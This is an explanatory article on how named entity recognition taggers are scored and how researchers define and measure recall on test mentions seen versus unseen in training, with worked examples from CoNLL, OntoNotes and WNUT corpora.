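# Seen and unseen names: measuring how named entity recognition models generalise beyond their training mentions

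## Named entity recognition and how it is scored

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type, such as person, location or organisation. Search, machine translation and text summarisation use it. The Message Understanding Conferences first set it as a competition task in 1995, according to *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017). Most systems today are taggers that learn from text in which people have marked the names.

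To test a tagger, researchers run it on a text it wasn't trained on and count how many of the names it finds. This text usually shares some names with the training text. London, for example, may well appear as a location in both. A good score can therefore come partly from remembering names and partly from recognising new ones, but only the second ability helps with names that first appear in next year's news.

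### Tokens, spans and types

To label the sentence "Anna Berg left Oslo to join Siemens.", a program first splits it into tokens, roughly its words and punctuation marks. An annotator then marks three spans (runs of one or more neighbouring tokens) and gives each a type: "Anna Berg" is a person (PER), "Oslo" a location (LOC) and "Siemens" an organisation (ORG). Many taggers work token by token, so a scheme called BIO turns the spans into one tag per token. B marks the first token of a name, I marks any later tokens in it, and O marks tokens outside any name.

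| Token | Anna | Berg | left | Oslo | to | join | Siemens | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC | O | O | B-ORG | O |

The B tag separates adjacent names of the same type, since an unbroken run of I-PER tags would merge two people into one. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang) describes a corpus tagged in this form. A year later, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) used a variant in which the first token of a name is normally tagged I, and B is used only when the name directly follows another of the same type. When one name contains another, both corpora usually mark only the outer one, so "University of Oslo" is tagged as an organisation and "Oslo" is not tagged separately as a location.

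A mention is a span together with its type. Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, reserve the word "entity" for the person or thing that the mention refers to. If "Anna Berg" appears in the first line of an article and "Berg" in the third, the article has two mentions of one entity, with two surface forms (exact strings of tokens). One surface form can also refer to different entities, as when "Valencia" is a city in one sentence and a football club in the next. This matters because a tagger that memorises names is memorising strings. A tagger that has stored "Anna Berg" has not also stored "Berg", and if it has stored "Valencia" only as a city, the stored type is wrong for the club.

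### Exact match, precision and recall

A tagger has to identify both the boundaries of a name and its type. Early scoring gave credit for each separately, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition* (2019). The CoNLL competitions instead used exact match, which is still the usual rule. A prediction counts as correct only if it covers exactly the same tokens as the annotator's label and has the same type.

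Suppose a very small test set has four sentences:

- Anna Berg left Oslo to join Siemens.
- Reuters reported from London that Harrow Bank had closed.
- Valencia signed Tomas Reyes from a club in Germany.
- Flooding cut the road to Kisumu.

They contain ten mentions, and Valencia refers to the football club. Suppose a tagger, A, gets seven of the mentions exactly right but labels Valencia a location, cuts "Harrow Bank" down to "Harrow", and misses Kisumu. Seven of its nine predictions are true positives (predictions that match a mention), and two are false positives (predictions that match none). The three mentions with no matching prediction are false negatives.

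Precision = true positives / all predictions = 7/9 = 77.8%

Recall = true positives / all mentions = 7/10 = 70.0%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 14/19 = 73.7%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Researchers normally pool the counts over all entity types before computing it, which they call micro-averaging.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) notes that under exact match, even the smallest boundary error counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Predicting "Harrow" therefore lowers tagger A's F1 more than missing Kisumu does. A relaxed rule, which accepts a prediction if it has the right type and captures part of the name, would count "Harrow" as correct and raise F1 to 16/19, or 84.2%, on the same output.

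Scoring software adds a smaller uncertainty. A tagger can produce an impossible sequence, such as an I-ORG straight after an O, and the scorer then needs a rule for where the name begins. *Analysing Cross-Lingual Transfer in Low-Resourced African Named Entity Recognition* (2023) uses a common repair, which changes the I to a B. According to *DeformAr* (2025), the scorer in the toolkit NCRF++ applies stricter rules that its developers did not document, and the papers that introduced the language models BERT and AraBERT did not report which scorer they used. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two published F1 scores may therefore mean very little.

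### Training, development and test sets

Researchers divide an annotated corpus into three parts. The tagger learns from the training set, and its developers compare settings on the development set and report results on the test set, which they keep separate so that nobody tunes a system to it. For English, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the training and development articles from the end of August 1996 and the test articles from December. The training set has 23,499 mentions and the test set has 5,648. Three months is long enough for new people to enter the news, though many of the same countries and companies remain in it.

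Five corpora, or families of corpora, recur in this literature:

- CoNLL-2002 has Spanish newswire and Dutch newspaper text from 2000, with four types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous.
- CoNLL-2003 has English Reuters stories and German newspaper articles, with the same four types.
- OntoNotes 5.0, released by Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues (2013), has 2.9 million words of English, Chinese and Arabic from sources that include news, telephone calls and the web; the manual for the Linguistic Data Consortium's *OntoNotes Release 5.0* lists 11 types of name and 7 of value, such as dates and sums of money.
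- ACE is a series of evaluations whose 2005 data, which Walker, Strassel and colleagues (2006), in *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus*, compiled, has about 1,800 files of English, Arabic and Chinese with entities, relations and events marked.
- WNUT-17 has social media text with six types, and Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, built it to test new names by discarding candidate development and test texts that contained any name annotated in training.

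Many later studies divide OntoNotes into the training, development and test sets that Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013) set out in *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes*.

Ordinary F1 is computed over mentions, so it gives more weight to frequent names, and a name that occurs fifty times in the test set counts fifty times. Derczynski and colleagues pointed out that a system can score well on a corpus that mentions London often just by always getting London right. They added a second F1 computed over distinct pairs of surface form and type, in which London counts once. Few other studies report a similar score.

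### What each kind of tagger can use

The main families of tagger differ in how much they can know about a name and how far around it they can look.

A conditional random field (CRF) is a statistical model that scores whole sequences of tags, using clues that its designers choose by hand. In the plain version that Augenstein and colleagues tested, the clues were the word itself, up to two words on either side, the pattern of capitals, and the word's beginning and ending. Kisumu appears in the fourth sentence above. If it never occurred in training, the model has learned nothing about the word itself and can use only "road", "to", the full stop, the capital K, and the letters at the start and end of the word.

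A recurrent tagger with character features processes the sentence one token at a time, usually in both directions, and keeps a running summary, so words such as "Flooding" and "cut" can also affect which label it chooses. A second small network processes each word letter by letter, so the tagger can learn useful spellings without anyone listing them. Such taggers usually also start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses.

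Researchers first train BERT, a language model, to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it by training it further on annotated sentences. It may therefore have processed the name Kisumu many times before its training included any NER tags. BERT's representation of each token depends on every other token in the input, which can be longer than one sentence. Tu and Lignos knew of no open reimplementation that matched the F1 of 92.4 published for BERT. They attributed the shortfall to context, because the original work gave the model as much of the surrounding document as would fit, while reimplementations give it one sentence at a time.

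A generative language model reads an instruction and a sentence and writes out the names, either inside a copy of the sentence or as a list. It can use type definitions in the instruction, worked examples, and what it learned about names in pretraining. When fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003, these models now score slightly higher than the older taggers. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, reported an F1 of 93.85 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, against 91.70 for a basic BERT tagger and 93.64 for the best older system in their comparison.

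The form of the answer affects these scores a great deal. The eight models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 93.59 on CoNLL-2003 when they wrote brackets into the sentence, and 61.62 when they had to give each name's character positions. The gap probably reflects the answer format rather than a weaker ability to recognise names. The limit on output length also affects scores. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) found that raising this limit added 0.052 to 0.085 to the relaxed F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the same fine-tuned models on Japanese medical case reports, largely because fewer lists were cut off early.

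Some errors depend on the annotators' conventions. CoNLL-2003 labels "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as miscellaneous because it puts adjectives formed from names in that category. LLaMA 3.1 labelled it a location, which is reasonable but wrong under exact match. Wrong entity types made up 38.2% of that model's errors.

A list of names also has no positions, so researchers often compare pairs of surface form and type instead of spans. Han and colleagues merged repeated pairs within a sentence, which reduced 15,119 test mentions to 12,919 pairs. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) keeps repeats but uses span matching only for BERT-style models, not generative ones, and treats F1 comparisons between the two as indicative only. The same caution applies to any comparison between these model families, including how well they handle new names.

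### The lookup tagger

A lookup tagger is a useful comparison because it relies only on memorised strings and ignores the surrounding words. It stores every string annotated in the training set with its most frequent label, then applies that label wherever the string appears again. Augenstein and colleagues, who call it a memorisation tagger, use the longest match, so "New York City" is chosen over "New York". The baseline in the CoNLL competitions was slightly stricter and used only strings with a single type in training.

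Suppose the training set included Oslo, Siemens, Reuters, London and Germany with the same types as in the ten test mentions, and Valencia only as a city. The table adds an imaginary tagger B, which labels new names well but often makes mistakes on names from the training set.

| Mention | True type | Type in training | Lookup tagger | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | LOC | LOC | correct | correct | correct |
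| Siemens | ORG | ORG | correct | correct | correct |
| Germany | LOC | LOC | correct | correct | correct |
| Reuters | ORG | ORG | correct | correct | PER |
| London | LOC | LOC | correct | correct | missed |
| Valencia | ORG | LOC | LOC | LOC | LOC |
| Anna Berg | PER | none | missed | correct | correct |
| Tomas Reyes | PER | none | missed | correct | correct |
| Harrow Bank | ORG | none | missed | "Harrow", ORG | correct |
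| Kisumu | LOC | none | missed | missed | correct |
| F1 | | | 62.5% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The lookup tagger makes six predictions and gets five right, for a precision of 83.3%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 62.5%, even though it has no general rule for recognising names. Its F1 in this toy example is close to the 59.61 that the baseline scored on the English CoNLL-2003 test set, where the winning system scored 88.76.

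Taggers A and B have the same precision, the same recall and the same F1. Yet A finds all five of the mentions that training had supplied with the right type and only two of the other five, while B finds three and four. Anyone choosing a tagger for text full of unfamiliar names would want B, and the overall score gives no reason to prefer it. To see the difference, one has to know which test mentions also occurred in training and count the two groups separately. (Valencia, a known string with a new type, is already a reminder that "new" needs a careful definition.)

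Even then, the count does not show how the tagger found the names. A lookup would also get five of tagger A's seven correct answers, but A may not have looked them up. It could have recognised London as a place from the words "reported from", for example. And A may have got Anna Berg right without using the rest of the sentence, if the training set contained an Anna Lind and an Anna Moe.

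## Definitions of an unseen mention

To sort test mentions into seen and unseen, a program collects the names that annotators marked in the training set, then looks up each test mention in that collection. Some researchers compare only the surface form, some also compare the type, and some compare single words. The choice matters for a name like Valencia, which was a city in training and a football club in the four test sentences above. Tagger A has found five of the six seen mentions if Valencia counts as seen, but all five seen mentions if it counts as unseen.

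Tu and Lignos give a small example. Its training set has two mentions, Newcastle (LOC) and UK (LOC), and its test set has three: John Brown (PER), Newcastle (ORG) and UK (LOC). Adding an invented training mention, Gordon Brown (PER), shows one more difference between the definitions.

### Comparing whole names

Augenstein and colleagues used the simplest rule. Let S be the set of surface forms of all the training mentions. A test mention is seen if its surface form is in S and unseen if it isn't, whatever its type. Newcastle and UK are seen, and John Brown is unseen. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, also splits names by exact surface form.

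The rule works well as long as most names keep the same type, but in the Usenet part of the ACE corpus they often don't. Three taggers averaged an F1 of only 1.01 out of 100 on seen names there, against 1.52 on unseen ones. Augenstein and colleagues examined the errors and found that the seen names had usually had a different label in training, so training had often given the taggers the wrong type. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the taggers did about as badly on unseen names.

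Tu and Lignos avoid this by adding the type. Let P be the set of all pairs of surface form and type among the training mentions. For a test mention with surface form s and type t, their rule is:

- If (s, t) is in P, the mention is seen.
- If s is in S but (s, t) is not in P, the mention is unseen-type.
- If s is not in S, the mention is unseen-tokens.

A combined group, unseen-any, covers every mention that isn't seen. For example, UK is seen, Newcastle is unseen-type and John Brown is unseen-tokens. "Tokens" means the whole sequence, so John Brown would still be unseen-tokens if the training set contained both John Smith and Gordon Brown.

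The two unseen groups test different abilities, and a tagger could easily be good at one and poor at the other. With an unseen-tokens mention, the tagger has no stored label for the full name and has to work from the surrounding words or from parts of the name. With an unseen-type mention, it has to override a stored label that is wrong. The spelling of "Newcastle" does not show whether a sentence is about the club, so the evidence has to come mainly from the context. Tu and Lignos found few unseen-type mentions in their English, Spanish and Dutch corpora, so recall on that group is measured on a small number of cases.

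Even a seen pair can mislead a tagger. Suppose the training set had Newcastle as a city nineteen times and as a club once. Newcastle (ORG) would then be seen under Tu and Lignos's rule, but a lookup tagger would still get it wrong, because it always uses the most frequent label. *Padārtha* has a separate group for such cases, with 1,227 test mentions whose correct label contradicts the most frequent label of their surface form. Fine-tuned models gave 27.4% to 32.6% of these the wrong label, which was at least as often as they gave the right one. (Another measure, the entity coverage ratio, replaces yes-or-no groups with a score for how often training gave a surface form the right label.)

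Tu and Lignos define a different category, type-confusable mentions, whose surface forms each have more than one type within the test set. A program can therefore find them without the training set.

### Comparing parts of names

John Brown and Kisumu are both unseen under the rules so far, but if Gordon Brown appears in the training data, the shared surname helps a tagger somewhat with John Brown. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) separate these cases in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*. Their rule uses one more list for each type t, containing all the words that occur in training mentions of that type except stop words (very common words such as "of" and "the").

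- If (s, t) is in P, the mention is an exact match.
- If it isn't, but at least one word of s is on the list for type t, the mention is a partial match.
- Otherwise the mention is new.

Leaving out stop words prevents meaningless matches. Otherwise, "Bank of England" would partly match "University of Oslo" because both contain "of".

An exact match is the same as a seen mention in Tu and Lignos's scheme, so the two papers' results for that group are comparable when the corpus and the set of types are the same. The other groups don't correspond. John Brown never occurs in training, but it is a partial match because "Brown" occurs in Gordon Brown and both are people. Newcastle (ORG) is new, even though the name occurs in full in training, because a match requires the same type and no organisation in the training set has "Newcastle" in its name. A single training mention of Newcastle United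 (ORG) would make Newcastle (ORG) a partial match.

Recall on partial matches measures how well a tagger can use familiar parts of a name, and recall on new mentions measures how well it does without them. Familiar parts can help in very different ways: one may be a surname that many people share, such as "Brown", and another may be a word that marks a type of organisation. If the training set contained Northern Bank, Harrow Bank would be a partial match through "Bank", which strongly indicates the type of the name but not which bank it is. A tagger could do well on partial matches just by learning a few dozen words like "Bank", "University" and "Inc."

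### Comparing single words

Ma and Hovy (2016), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, started from words instead of names. They used two word lists. One has every word in the training text, whether or not it is part of a name. The other has every word for which their pretrained word embeddings have an entry. This gives four groups of test mentions:

| Group | Words missing from the training text | Words missing from the embeddings | Mentions in the English CoNLL-2003 test set |
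|---|---|---|---|
| In-vocabulary | none | none | 3,773 |
| Out of training vocabulary | at least one | none | 1,597 |
| Out of embedding vocabulary | none | at least one | 8 |
| Out of both vocabularies | at least one | at least one | 270 |

For names of several words, Ma and Hovy give a rule only for the last group and say the others work similarly. A name belongs to the last group if it has a word missing from the training text and a word missing from the embeddings, though these can be different words.

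These groups show what information a tagger had about the words in a name. If a word is missing only from the training text, the tagger has an embedding for it but no labelled example, so this group tests whether embeddings can make up for the missing examples. If a word is missing from both the training text and the embeddings, the tagger has only its spelling and context. The group of eight is too small to test anything.

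The split depends on which embeddings a researcher chooses, and this choice can also have a large effect on performance. Ma and Hovy's tagger reached an F1 of 91.21 with GloVe embeddings and 84.91 with Word2Vec. They suggested that a vocabulary mismatch might be one reason, because the Word2Vec set distinguishes capitals and leaves out many punctuation marks and digits. The definition also works poorly for BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and so has some representation for almost any word.

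A name can be new even when all its words appear in the training text. Ma and Hovy found that 1,867 of the 5,648 test mentions contain at least one word missing from the training text. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais (2020), in *HardEval*, compared whole surface forms and found 2,600 unseen mentions in the same test set. About 730 mentions, or 13% of the test set, are therefore new names made up entirely of words from the training text, and a split by words counts them as familiar.

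Bernier-Colborne and Langlais also sort individual tokens, including those outside names. They call a token "unseen" if it does not occur in the training set, and "diff" if it does but its label in the test sentence is not its most frequent training label. For example, "and" is almost always outside a name, so it is a diff token in "Monopolies and Mergers Commission". "British" usually has the miscellaneous label, so it is a diff token in "British Airways Plc". The CoNLL-2003 test set has 5,656 unseen tokens and 1,092 diff tokens. More than half of the unseen tokens, 3,119, are outside names, where the correct label is O. A tagger that never found a name would label all 3,119 correctly, so Bernier-Colborne and Langlais warn against using the score on unseen tokens alone.

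Bernier-Colborne and Langlais also implemented a stricter version of diff, in which the word must never have had its correct label in training. This is close to unseen-type, but applies to single words. They preferred the looser version, which also includes words whose correct label was merely uncommon in training.

The next table applies all five definitions to the Newcastle example, with Gordon Brown added to the training set. It assumes that "John" does not occur in the training text and that the embeddings include all four words.

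| Definition | John Brown (PER) | Newcastle (ORG) | UK (LOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenstein and colleagues | unseen | seen | seen |
| Tu and Lignos | unseen-tokens | unseen-type | seen |
| Taillé and colleagues | partial match | new | exact match |
| Ma and Hovy | out of training vocabulary | in-vocabulary | in-vocabulary |
| Bernier-Colborne and Langlais, by token | "John" unseen, "Brown" neither | diff | neither |

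Only UK is familiar under every definition. If the training text mentioned a John Smith, John Brown would become in-vocabulary under Ma and Hovy's definition but stay unseen under those of Augenstein and colleagues and of Tu and Lignos.

### Choices that move mentions between groups

Two researchers can follow the same definition and still get different groups, because each definition leaves some details to the programmer.

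Whether a mention counts as unseen can depend on letter case. Tu and Lignos match case exactly, as do Taillé and colleagues, so LONDON, as a news agency might print it at the top of a story, is a different surface form from London. The effect is largest when the training and test texts follow different conventions. Augenstein and colleagues trained taggers on OntoNotes newswire, where names begin with capitals, and tested them on other corpora. The lowest score was an F1 of 0, on ACE broadcast news, where the names are all in lower case. If case must match, those names count as unseen even if the same names are common in the training set. If case is ignored, many of them count as seen, although the taggers failed to recognise them. It seems sensible to ignore case only if the model converts its input to lower case.

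Whether a mention is unseen also depends on where the name begins and ends. Siemens and Siemens AG are different surface forms, so a test mention of one is unseen if the training data contains only the other. Taillé and colleagues would call it a partial match, but a two-way split has no such category. Corpora also differ in how much text they include in a name. ACE marks both a short span, the head, and a longer one, the extent, which can include words around the name. Augenstein and colleagues used the extents, and longer strings are less likely to recur exactly.

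A string can also occur in the training text without being a mention. Under the outer-name rule in CoNLL-2003, a training set could contain University of Oslo (ORG) many times and never mark Oslo by itself. Tu and Lignos collect only annotated mentions, so they would class a test mention of Oslo (LOC) as unseen-tokens. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais explicitly do the same when they count whole names. Ma and Hovy would treat Oslo as a known word. Augenstein and colleagues define unseen names as those with surface forms "present only in the test", which could mean either, so anyone reproducing their counts has to choose. Counting annotated mentions is probably better for a study of memorised labels, since the tagger can't learn from an unmarked Oslo that Oslo is a location and may even learn the wrong label.

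Annotation errors have a similar effect. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais found 18 mentions of "Santa Fe" in the CoNLL-2003 test set that are short for the company name Santa Fe Pacific Gold Corp. The annotators labelled 16 as organisations and two as locations, though those two clearly refer to the company as well. In the training set, "Santa" occurs only in the names of two places, Santa Maria de Pocosol and Santa Barbara, and one person, Santa Puglisi. Taillé and colleagues' rule would therefore count the two mislabelled mentions as partial matches, because they share "Santa" with the two places. The 16 correctly labelled mentions would count as new, unless "Fe" occurs in the name of another organisation in the training set.

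Changing the set of entity types can change whether many mentions count as seen or unseen. To compare corpora, Taillé and colleagues merged two OntoNotes types, LOC and GPE (countries, cities and other places with a government), into a single location type. A name labelled GPE in training and LOC in the test would be a new pair of name and type before the merge and a seen pair after it. Augenstein and colleagues kept only people, locations and organisations and relabelled all other names as O, which removes some surface forms from the list of training mentions. A name labelled only as miscellaneous in training was a known name with another type before this change, and is unmarked text after it.

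Finally, the programmer has to decide whether names in the development set count as seen. They should count if the tagger learned from that set. The organisers of the CoNLL and MUC competitions allowed this. Augenstein and colleagues kept the development sets out of training, so for their taggers only the training names count. Ma and Hovy did the same for their main result, but they also tried training on both sets, which raised F1 from 91.21 to 91.37. Comparing this second tagger's test mentions with the training set alone would label as unseen some names that the tagger had learned from.

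All of these groups depend on the training data and not on the tagger, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every system trained on the same data. The groups change with the split between training and test data. For practical use, Bernier-Colborne and Langlais recommend repeating the analysis over several random splits, so that the result doesn't depend on which articles are in the usual test set.

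### Two meanings of "unseen type"

In Tu and Lignos's scheme, an unseen-type mention is a surface form that appears in training, but never with the label it has in this mention. The label itself normally appears in training with other names. For example, the English CoNLL-2003 training set has 6,321 organisation mentions, so a tagger trained on it has many examples of organisations even if none of them is called Newcastle.

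Other researchers use "unseen type" for a label that was absent from training. A tagger trained only on people, locations and organisations might be tested on data that also marks products. The product label is new whether or not the names appeared in training. Calling this a "new entity type" avoids the confusion. Taken literally, the Newcastle example fits both meanings, because its tiny training set contains no organisations. It works as an illustration of a new pair only if one imagines that the rest of the training set contains some.

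To label Newcastle as a club, a tagger has to choose between labels it was trained on, but to label a product for the first time, it needs information about what counts as a product. A CRF or an ordinary fine-tuned BERT tagger chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its recall on any label outside that list is zero. A generative language model can at least attempt a new label if the instruction defines it. Including new labels in a test of unseen names would therefore lower the scores of fixed-label taggers for a reason unrelated to the names. When Taillé and colleagues tested on other corpora, they avoided this by dropping every entity type with no counterpart in CoNLL-2003.

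The wording in other papers doesn't always show what they treat as unseen. Derczynski and colleagues made the names new in WNUT-17, not the types, though they write of systems that can handle "rare and emerging entity types". Their filter removed names found in the training set regardless of type, so the design excludes unseen-type mentions as well as seen ones. The dataset can test how well a tagger finds new names, but it has no seen names for comparison.

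"Unseen" has further meanings in entity linking, the task of matching each name to an entry in a database. In one test set in *LELA* (2026), only the pairing of name and database entry is certain to be new, so the name may have appeared in training. *LongBEL* (2026) divides biomedical mentions by whether the concept occurred in training, so a new name for a disease that did occur can count as seen.

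## Calculating the gap between seen and unseen recall

Once the definition is settled, calculating the gap is mostly a matter of counting. The mentions that annotators marked in the test set are usually called gold mentions, to distinguish them from the tagger's predictions. With the pair-based definition of Tu and Lignos, the steps are:

1. Sort the gold mentions into seen and unseen.
2. Run the tagger on the whole test set, as in an ordinary test.
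3. Count the gold mentions in each group that have an exact match among the predictions.
4. Divide each count by the number of mentions in the group, then subtract unseen recall from seen recall.

Step 1 has to treat training and test strings the same way. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (2021) lowercases mentions and removes punctuation before comparing them, so "IL-2" in the training set would match "IL2" in the test set. Tu and Lignos make neither change.

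In the ten-mention example, tagger A found all five seen mentions and two of the five unseen ones, so its gap is 100 − 40 = 60 points. Tagger B found three seen mentions and four unseen ones, so its gap is 60 − 80 = −20 points. Negative gaps are possible but unusual in practice.

### How the two recalls combine

Suppose the test set has N gold mentions, of which N_seen are seen and N_unseen are unseen, and the tagger finds H_seen and H_unseen of them. Every gold mention is in exactly one group, so overall recall is

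R_all = (H_seen + H_unseen) / N

The number found in each group is the group's size times its recall. If u is the unseen share, N_unseen / N, this becomes

R_all = (1 − u) × R_seen + u × R_unseen

Overall recall is therefore a weighted average whose weights depend on the corpus, not the tagger. Taggers A and B both have an overall recall of 70% only because u is 0.5. If 10% of mentions were unseen, overall recall would be 94% for A and 62% for B. If 90% were unseen, it would be 46% for A and 78% for B.

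The same formula works for any score that is a fraction of a fixed set of items. *LongBEL*, the entity linking paper, reports all the figures needed to check this. In one of its corpora, 71.2% of the mentions refer to a concept that occurred in training. One model links 78.2% of those mentions correctly and 16.7% of the rest, which gives a weighted average of 60.5% and matches the overall figure in the paper.

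Tu and Lignos print overall and unseen recall but not seen recall, so the formula is useful for filling in the missing number. They tested BERT on ReCoNLL, a version of the English CoNLL-2003 data with some annotation errors corrected. Its overall recall was 92.36 and its recall on all unseen mentions was 87.94, with an unseen share of 0.476. Rearranging the formula gives

R_seen = (92.36 − 0.476 × 87.94) / 0.524 = 96.38

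Gap = 96.38 − 87.94 = 8.44 points

The two printed figures differ by only 4.4 points, about half the real gap, because the overall figure already includes the unseen mentions. Dividing this difference by 1 − u also gives the real gap. BERT missed about 107 of 2,960 seen mentions and 324 of 2,688 unseen ones, so three quarters of the missed mentions were unseen. The printed recalls are averages over five training runs, but the formula still holds because u is the same in every run.

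If BERT's two recalls stayed the same and only the mix of names changed, its overall recall would fall in a straight line:

| Unseen share | 0% | 25% | 47.6% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 96.4 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 87.9 |

Recall would fall by 0.84 points for every extra ten percentage points of unseen mentions. Moving to a different corpus would probably also change the recall on seen mentions and the recall on unseen mentions. Augenstein and colleagues trained and tested Stanford NER, a CRF tagger, separately on each of their corpora. Its recall on seen mentions was 97.3% in the CoNLL-2003 development set but only 69.8% in ACE newswire. The table therefore shows how much the mix of seen and unseen names matters, but it does not predict recall on new text.

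### Precision and F1 for each group

Recall is easy to split because every gold mention is either seen or unseen, but a false positive has no gold mention to place it in a group. If a tagger labels "Flooding" as a person, for example, the error doesn't clearly belong to either group. Tu and Lignos therefore report only recall on their subsets.

Researchers who want precision or F1 for each group need a rule for false positives, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Tagger A has two false positives, Valencia (LOC) and Harrow (ORG). Here are its scores under three possible rules:

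| Where a false positive goes | Seen F1 | Unseen F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the group of the predicted pair | 90.9 | 50.0 | 40.9 |
| To the group of the gold mention it overlaps | 100.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Nowhere | 100.0 | 57.1 | 42.9 |

The tagger's output and its 60-point recall gap are the same in every row. The first rule splits the Valencia error between the seen and unseen groups. The gold mention, Valencia (ORG), is unseen, so missing it lowers unseen recall. The prediction, Valencia (LOC), matches a training pair, so it lowers seen precision. The second rule puts both parts of the error in the same group, but it doesn't cover "Flooding", which overlaps no gold mention.

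Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, use a version of the first rule. They sort mentions into buckets by properties such as label consistency, the share of a string's training occurrences that have a given label. They calculate a separate value for a wrong prediction, using the label the tagger gave it. If Valencia was always a city in training and the tagger mistakes the club for the city, the wrong prediction goes into the highest bucket and the missed club into the lowest.

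*Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) reports scores from which its rule for false positives can be worked out. It tested a lookup tagger on CoNLL04, a corpus with entities and relations, where half of the test mentions are seen. The tagger's F1 was 86.0 on seen mentions and 59.7 overall. If the seen score left out false positives, an F1 of 86.0 would mean that the tagger found about 75% of the seen mentions, or 38% of all mentions. Its overall F1 could then be no higher than about 55, even with no false positives. The reported 59.7 is higher, so false positives must count against the seen group. This fits the first rule, since every string that a lookup tagger predicts comes from the training set.

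Solving for the two unknowns gives a recall of roughly 98% on seen mentions and a precision of about 77%. The lookup tagger finds nearly every name it has stored, but it also marks many strings that are not names in that sentence or have another type there. Its F1 of 86.0 is well below the 95 or so that the neural models reached, which makes it look as if it were worse at finding known names.

*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* also reports F1 for each of its three groups. For BERT on CoNLL-2003, the scores are 95.7 for exact matches, 88.8 for partial matches and 82.2 for new mentions. Weighted by the groups' shares of the test set (52%, 20% and 28%), these average 90.5, the same as the overall F1. If the group scores left out false positives, their average would be noticeably higher than the overall score, so the group scores probably include them.

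The first rule is useful to someone running a tagger on new text, who can check whether a predicted name was in the training data and may want to know how far to trust the prediction in each case. Precision grouped by predicted string measures this. However, it is calculated over a different set of mentions from recall, so an F1 that combines the two is hard to interpret.

Augenstein and colleagues come closest to the third rule. They scored seen and unseen names on "positive test samples" only, which leaves out predictions on ordinary text, so a tagger that labelled far too many ordinary words as names would lose little. For Stanford NER on the CoNLL-2003 test set, precision for the two groups combined is about 91.6, against 88.8 in the ordinary test. Combined recall is also higher, at 86.6 against 85.4, although dropping false positives shouldn't affect recall. This may be because the method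 doesn't penalise some boundary errors, such as a prediction that runs past the end of a name. Their recall figures are therefore not quite comparable with those of Tu and Lignos, who also define "unseen" differently.

### Counting each name once

The second F1 in WNUT-17 avoids some of these problems by comparing sets of distinct pairs instead of individual mentions. All seven systems that Derczynski and colleagues compared scored 1.0 to 2.8 points lower on it than on ordinary F1. The ranking also changed slightly. SJTU-Adapt was ahead of Arcada on ordinary F1, 40.42 to 39.98, but behind it on distinct pairs, 37.62 to 37.77.

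Derczynski and colleagues suggest the systems were missing the rarer names. The drop may be small because the team chose texts in which few names recur. It could be larger on the CoNLL-2003 test set, where Augenstein and colleagues counted 4,937 mentions of people, places and organisations but only 2,338 distinct surface forms.

A set comparison ignores consistency. A system that finds London once and misses it 49 times gets the same credit as one that finds it every time. An error made once also counts the same as one repeated fifty times. This may be acceptable for a study of new names, but a set comparison doesn't replace recall over mentions.

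### Small groups and chance

The unseen-type group in ReCoNLL has only 85 mentions. BERT's average recall on it was 85.29, and a different 85 mentions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, which for a recall p on n mentions is √(p(1 − p)/n):

√(0.853 × 0.147 / 85) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 78 to 93. Reducing the standard error to one point would take around 1,275 such mentions, fifteen times as many as the corpus has.

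Apart from the other BERT variant, the next best system on this group was Flair, a tagger built on a language model that works letter by letter. Its recall was 78.53, nearly seven points lower, a difference of fewer than six mentions. Both taggers worked on the same 85 mentions, so a careful comparison would look at those that only one of them found. If BERT found six that Flair missed and missed none that Flair found, the lead would be fairly convincing, but a split of sixteen to ten could easily be chance. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases.

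An even smaller group in OntoNotes has 41 mentions that are both unseen-tokens and type-confusable. BERT's lead there was 19.51 points, but Tu and Lignos point out that this comes to eight mentions. They left the group out of their comparison of BERT and Flair because it had too little data.

Estimates from the large groups are much more reliable. BERT's standard error on ReCoNLL is about 0.6 points for unseen mentions and 0.3 for seen ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the gap. A gap of 8.4 points is therefore clearly not due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula treats mentions as independent. A tagger that gets one of the 18 mentions of "Santa Fe" in the CoNLL-2003 test set wrong is likely to get several wrong. Resampling whole documents instead of single mentions would account for this.

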